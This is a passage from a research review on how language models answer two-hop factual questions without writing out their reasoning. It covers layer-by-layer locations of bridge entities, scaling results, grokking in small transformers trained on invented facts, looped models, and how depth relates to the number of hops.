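| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 of 28 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 of 48 | 0.75 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.56 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 of 36 | 0.72 | 10 |

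Reading ends earlier in Llama than in any of the Qwen models, so model family again seems to matter. Within Qwen2.5, it ends at a shallower relative depth in the larger model, but one pair can't establish a trend. Shi reports values for every second layer of the 7B and 8B models, but a one-layer error in Qwen2.5-7B would change its relative depth by only 0.04, far too little to explain the 0.30 difference from Llama-3-8B.

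The 14B result also has some indirect support. Shi chose layer 36 using the same rule as for the smaller models and trained the hidden state there to represent a newly taught bridge entity. The model then answered 78% of the two-hop questions that depended on the new facts, compared with 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that the layer was suitable for representing the bridge entity, although Shi didn't try other layers in that model.

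### Size and accuracy

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues reported that larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second. Their first-hop test checked whether a description of Stevie Wonder made his name more prominent at the mention-end token. For the second hop, they did the following:

1. Run the two-hop prompt and a single-fact prompt that names Stevie Wonder, and compare the model's predictions for the next token.
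2. Shift the hidden state at the mention-end token very slightly, in the direction that most increases the logit lens's score for his name.
3. Check whether the two predictions become more alike.

If the model uses Stevie Wonder to find his mother, a stronger representation of him should bring the two predictions closer together. They measured similarity with the consistency score,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2),$$

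where $p_2$ and $p_1$ are the predictions for the two-hop and single-fact prompts and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is larger when two distributions differ more. The table gives the share of prompts with the expected effect at the best layer, compared with 50% by chance.

| Model | First hop, changing the song | First hop, changing the relation | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
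| LLaMA 2 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

Results by type of fact followed the same pattern. When the song changed, the number of types with strong first-hop evidence rose from 18 of 52 at 7B to 34 at 70B. The number with strong second-hop evidence fell from 10 to 5 between the same sizes.

The second-hop result is hard to interpret because the test strengthens the bridge entity in the form suited to output. Shi later found that a bridge in that form was of little use for a second lookup. In LLaMA 2 7B, the effect also peaked one layer below the top, which leaves almost no layers for looking up a mother. The test may therefore have missed improvements in how larger models use the bridge entity. It does show that making the name more prominent didn't help the 70B model more often than the smaller ones.

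Later models answer two-hop questions much more accurately. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly without writing out its reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro with filler tokens answered 60% and 34%. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts in this way, and proposed testing them by asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. However, the question combines two independent facts, so it doesn't require a bridge entity.

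Newer models aren't always better on chains, since Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4.5. The choice of facts also matters. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop accuracy rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, which nearly closed the large gap between them. The developers haven't published these models' sizes, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement comes from scale. Shi's comparison within one model family is cleaner. On the same 213 chains, with the original facts, Qwen2.5 answered 54% correctly at 7B and 61% at 14B.

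Better accuracy doesn't show where either hop takes place. A model might improve because it identifies John Lennon in an earlier layer, represents him in a more usable form at the same layer as before, can recall more facts about him in its upper layers, or has memorised more direct links from songs to spouses. Each of these changes would raise the score, but they would have different effects on a map of the layers.

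### Models trained from scratch

Researchers rarely know which facts a pretrained model has seen together. Training a small model on invented facts removes this uncertainty. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-layer model on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. A two-hop query consisted of the head entity and the two relations, as in "Imagine performer spouse". The training data included every fact on its own, but the two-hop examples used only 95% of the facts.

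With 7.2 two-hop examples for each of those facts, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop queries built from the same facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. On two-hop queries built from the remaining 5% of facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

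After grokking, the model resolved the bridge entity at the first relation by layer 5 and used layers 6–8 to find the answer at the second relation. The hops occur in the usual order, but layer 5 of 8 is a relative depth of 0.63, about twice the largest value for a pretrained model in the first table.

The experiment also shows that a bridge entity can be decodable without the model using it. The logit lens decoded the bridge at layer 5 throughout grokking, but at the start, replacing that state had little effect on the answer. The prompt format helps explain this. "Imagine performer" is both a complete single-fact prompt and the start of the two-hop query, and the causal mask makes the state at "performer" identical in both. Training on single facts requires the model to predict "Lennon" from that position, so his name must be present there by the top layer whether or not a second lookup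 uses it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the late switch to how much the model has to store. Memorising everything would require storing the 40,000 single facts and about 273,600 two-hop answers, while doing two lookups requires at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Training includes a penalty on large weights (weight decay), which favours the solution that stores less, and a stronger penalty made grokking happen sooner.

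The model needs the second copy because it does the second lookup in the upper layers, which can't use facts stored only in the lower ones. If a fact never appears as the second hop in training, nothing pushes the model to store a copy there, which explains the failure on the remaining 5%. As a check, the team trained models to compare two entities, for example by age. These models can look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, and they did generalise to facts they had seen only on their own.

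Larger models learned in fewer training steps but behaved the same way, so size alone didn't remove the limitation. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions how closely grokking and the two-step route are linked. In models that share weights between layers, it found that the route used on familiar data was the same before and after grokking, and that grokking and the two-step route could each occur without the other.

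### Which fact can be new

The first experiment tested the remaining 5% of facts in questions where neither hop's fact had appeared in a two-hop training example, so it couldn't show which hop caused the failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained a similar 8-layer model and separately tested questions where only the first or only the second fact was new to two-hop use. In the table, "yes" means the fact belongs to the set used to build two-hop training examples, and "no" means the model saw it only on its own. The last column is for a model that shares weights between layers.

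| First fact used in two-hop training? | Second fact used in two-hop training? | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | about 100% | 100% |
| no | yes | over 80% | 97% |
| yes | no | near 0% | 97% |
| no | no | near 0% | 84% |

The standard model can therefore use a fact it learned only as a single fact for the first hop, but not for the second. For example, if it learned only as a single fact that Lennon performed "Imagine", it can still find the performer's spouse, provided other training queries asked for the spouse of the performer of another Lennon song. If it learned Lennon's spouse only as a single fact, it fails, even though it can state that fact when asked directly.

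To explain why the model succeeded with new first facts, the experimenters replaced the bridge state at layer 5 with a state for the same entity from another single fact. In the running example, the replacement would be Lennon's state from a prompt about a different song. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong, because the model represented the same entity differently in each context. Later, states from facts used in two-hop training began to work as replacements, at about the time that accuracy rose on new combinations of those facts. States from the other facts began to work later still, as accuracy rose on queries with a new first fact. The second lookup apparently generalises once the model represents Lennon in much the same way whichever song leads to him.

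In one of two further tests on the failure with new second facts, the experimenters used a linear map to predict the top-layer state from the layer 5 state. The predictions were almost perfect for single facts but less accurate at the second relation of two-hop queries. The upper layers only have to convert an already resolved answer into output for a single fact, whereas for a two-hop query they have to combine the bridge entity with a relation.

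The other test blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, blocking attention to the head entity had the largest effect in the lower layers and only a minor effect in layers 6–8. For two-hop queries, blocking the second relation's attention to the first had almost no effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6–8. So in this model the transfer takes place in the top three layers. Biran and colleagues' pretrained models showed no such sharp boundary.

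The experimenters then trained layers 6–8 directly on the missing facts, giving them hidden states for the entity and relation instead of words. Accuracy on queries with a new second fact improved greatly, even though the training included no new two-hop examples. This result is strong evidence that the model had failed on these queries because its upper layers couldn't look up those facts from a hidden state.

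### Sharing weights between layers

A looped model passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once. In the 8-layer version, layers 5–8 have the same weights as layers 1–4. A fact the model learns in its lower half is therefore also available in its upper half without a second copy.

Shared weights help little unless the upper half receives the bridge entity in a familiar form. The layers learned to look up Lennon's spouse from the word "Lennon", so the state produced by "Imagine performer" has to resemble the one they receive for his name. To check this, the experimenters compared the bridge state at layer 5 with the state for the entity's own name at layer 1. The cosine similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and almost exactly zero in the standard one. This fits Shi's finding that the form of the bridge entity matters in pretrained models too.

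Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights let models use new second facts, though only after much longer training. The later study also tried sentences built from Wikidata. Looped models answered 74–79% correctly when only the second fact was new, and 62–66% when both were new. An appendix gives lower figures than the table for queries with a new first fact. There, the 8-layer looped model scored about 80% when the second fact was familiar and 60% when it wasn't. A shallower looped model, with 4 layers, reached only about 10% when both facts were new, while 16- and 24-layer models learned faster and generalised better.

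When layers share weights, the layer where a lookup happens no longer identifies a separate store of facts. The second lookup still began around layer 6, but the weights that perform it are also used at layer 2.

Writing out the bridge entity also feeds it back through the lower layers. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on every individual fact but kept a tenth of the entities out of the two-hop examples. On two-hop queries about those entities, a model trained to answer directly scored 0%, while one trained to write the bridge first scored 100%. Both models had the same number of layers and were trained on all the individual facts, so neither depth nor missing facts explains the difference.

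### Longer chains and more layers

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* varied the number of layers and the number of hops together. Each row of the table uses an amount of training data that was enough for a 12-layer model.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

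The model exceeded 90% only when it had at least one more layer than the number of hops. This is consistent with each lookup using the result from the layer below, with perhaps one layer for collecting the relations. Interventions on a 12-layer model are also consistent with this order. Changing the first bridge entity had its largest effect at layer 1, and changing the second had an effect mainly at layers 2 and 3.

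The study also proves a lower bound on the number of layers $L$ for some sets of relations:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $k$ is the number of hops, $p$ the number of bits per value, $d$ the length of the hidden state and $H$ the number of attention heads in each layer. The relations come before the head entity in the prompt, so only the tokens from the head entity onwards can combine them with it. Those tokens receive information about the relations only through attention, which can carry only a limited number of bits per layer. Longer chains have more possible combinations of relations, so they need more bits and eventually more layers.

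The proof assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the head entity. The bound is also extremely loose. For the study's model, with $d = 768$, $H = 12$ and 16-bit values, it requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The measured accuracies are much better evidence about depth.

Longer chains also needed far more training data. With 20 relations, the model required ten times as many examples for three hops as for two, and a hundred times as many for four. Larger models with up to 770 million parameters still needed much more data for longer chains. The number of relation combinations was the main cause, since restricting the first two relations to one option each brought the four-hop requirement down to the two-hop level. Teaching short chains first reduced the hundredfold increase to fivefold.

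In this study's questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the trained model resolved every bridge entity at the final token, which is not the usual position. Classifiers trained to detect the bridges did poorly at the other positions, and replacing states at the tokens between the name and the final token had no noticeable effect. In Wang and colleagues' model, the bridge was at the end of its description. The training format may explain the difference. This study's single facts had the form "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", so the model was not trained to predict Robert at the end of "the instructor of Jennifer".

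### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that a transformer can learn to resolve hops in order, and that the training data can determine which facts it can use for the second hop. We can't infer from them which layers a pretrained model uses. Even small models differed, with the bridge entity appearing at layer 1 of 12 in one and by layer 5 of 8 in another. The invented facts are also random, so the models can't guess answers from the kinds of association found in real text.

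Some results from pretrained models show the same asymmetry between the hops. For example, the models that Balesni and colleagues tested did better when only the first fact was invented than when both were. A real second fact will have appeared in many contexts during pretraining, possibly including some that described its subject without naming it.

Shi's tests of AlphaEdit, a method that changes a fact by editing early MLP sublayers, are more direct. The three models answered 30–58% of the two-hop questions correctly when AlphaEdit changed only the first fact of a chain, but only 6–12% when it changed only the second. We would expect this gap if the second lookup happens above the layers that hold the edited fact. But AlphaEdit also ties a fact to the name of its subject, and the question never names the second hop's subject, the bridge entity. The edit may fail because the model's representation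 of the bridge entity doesn't match the form the edit was tied to, even if the model resolves that entity early enough.

Depth alone is unlikely to limit large models to two hops, since even a 32-layer model has far more than the five layers that small models needed for four hops. The limit seems more likely to be whether the upper layers can look up the required facts. Researchers could test this in an open model with public training data by comparing second facts that often appear in composed sentences with second facts that are equally common but rarely appear in such sentences.

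The largest model that Biran and colleagues mapped, LLaMA 3 70B, dates from 2024. GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 have accuracy results but no layer maps, and only their developers can read their hidden states. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 are much larger than LLaMA 3 70B and have public weights. Brauer and colleagues decoded bridge entities in both but didn't locate either hop. Mapping either model on the queries used for LLaMA 3 70B would show whether the small gap between bridge and answer persists at a larger scale.
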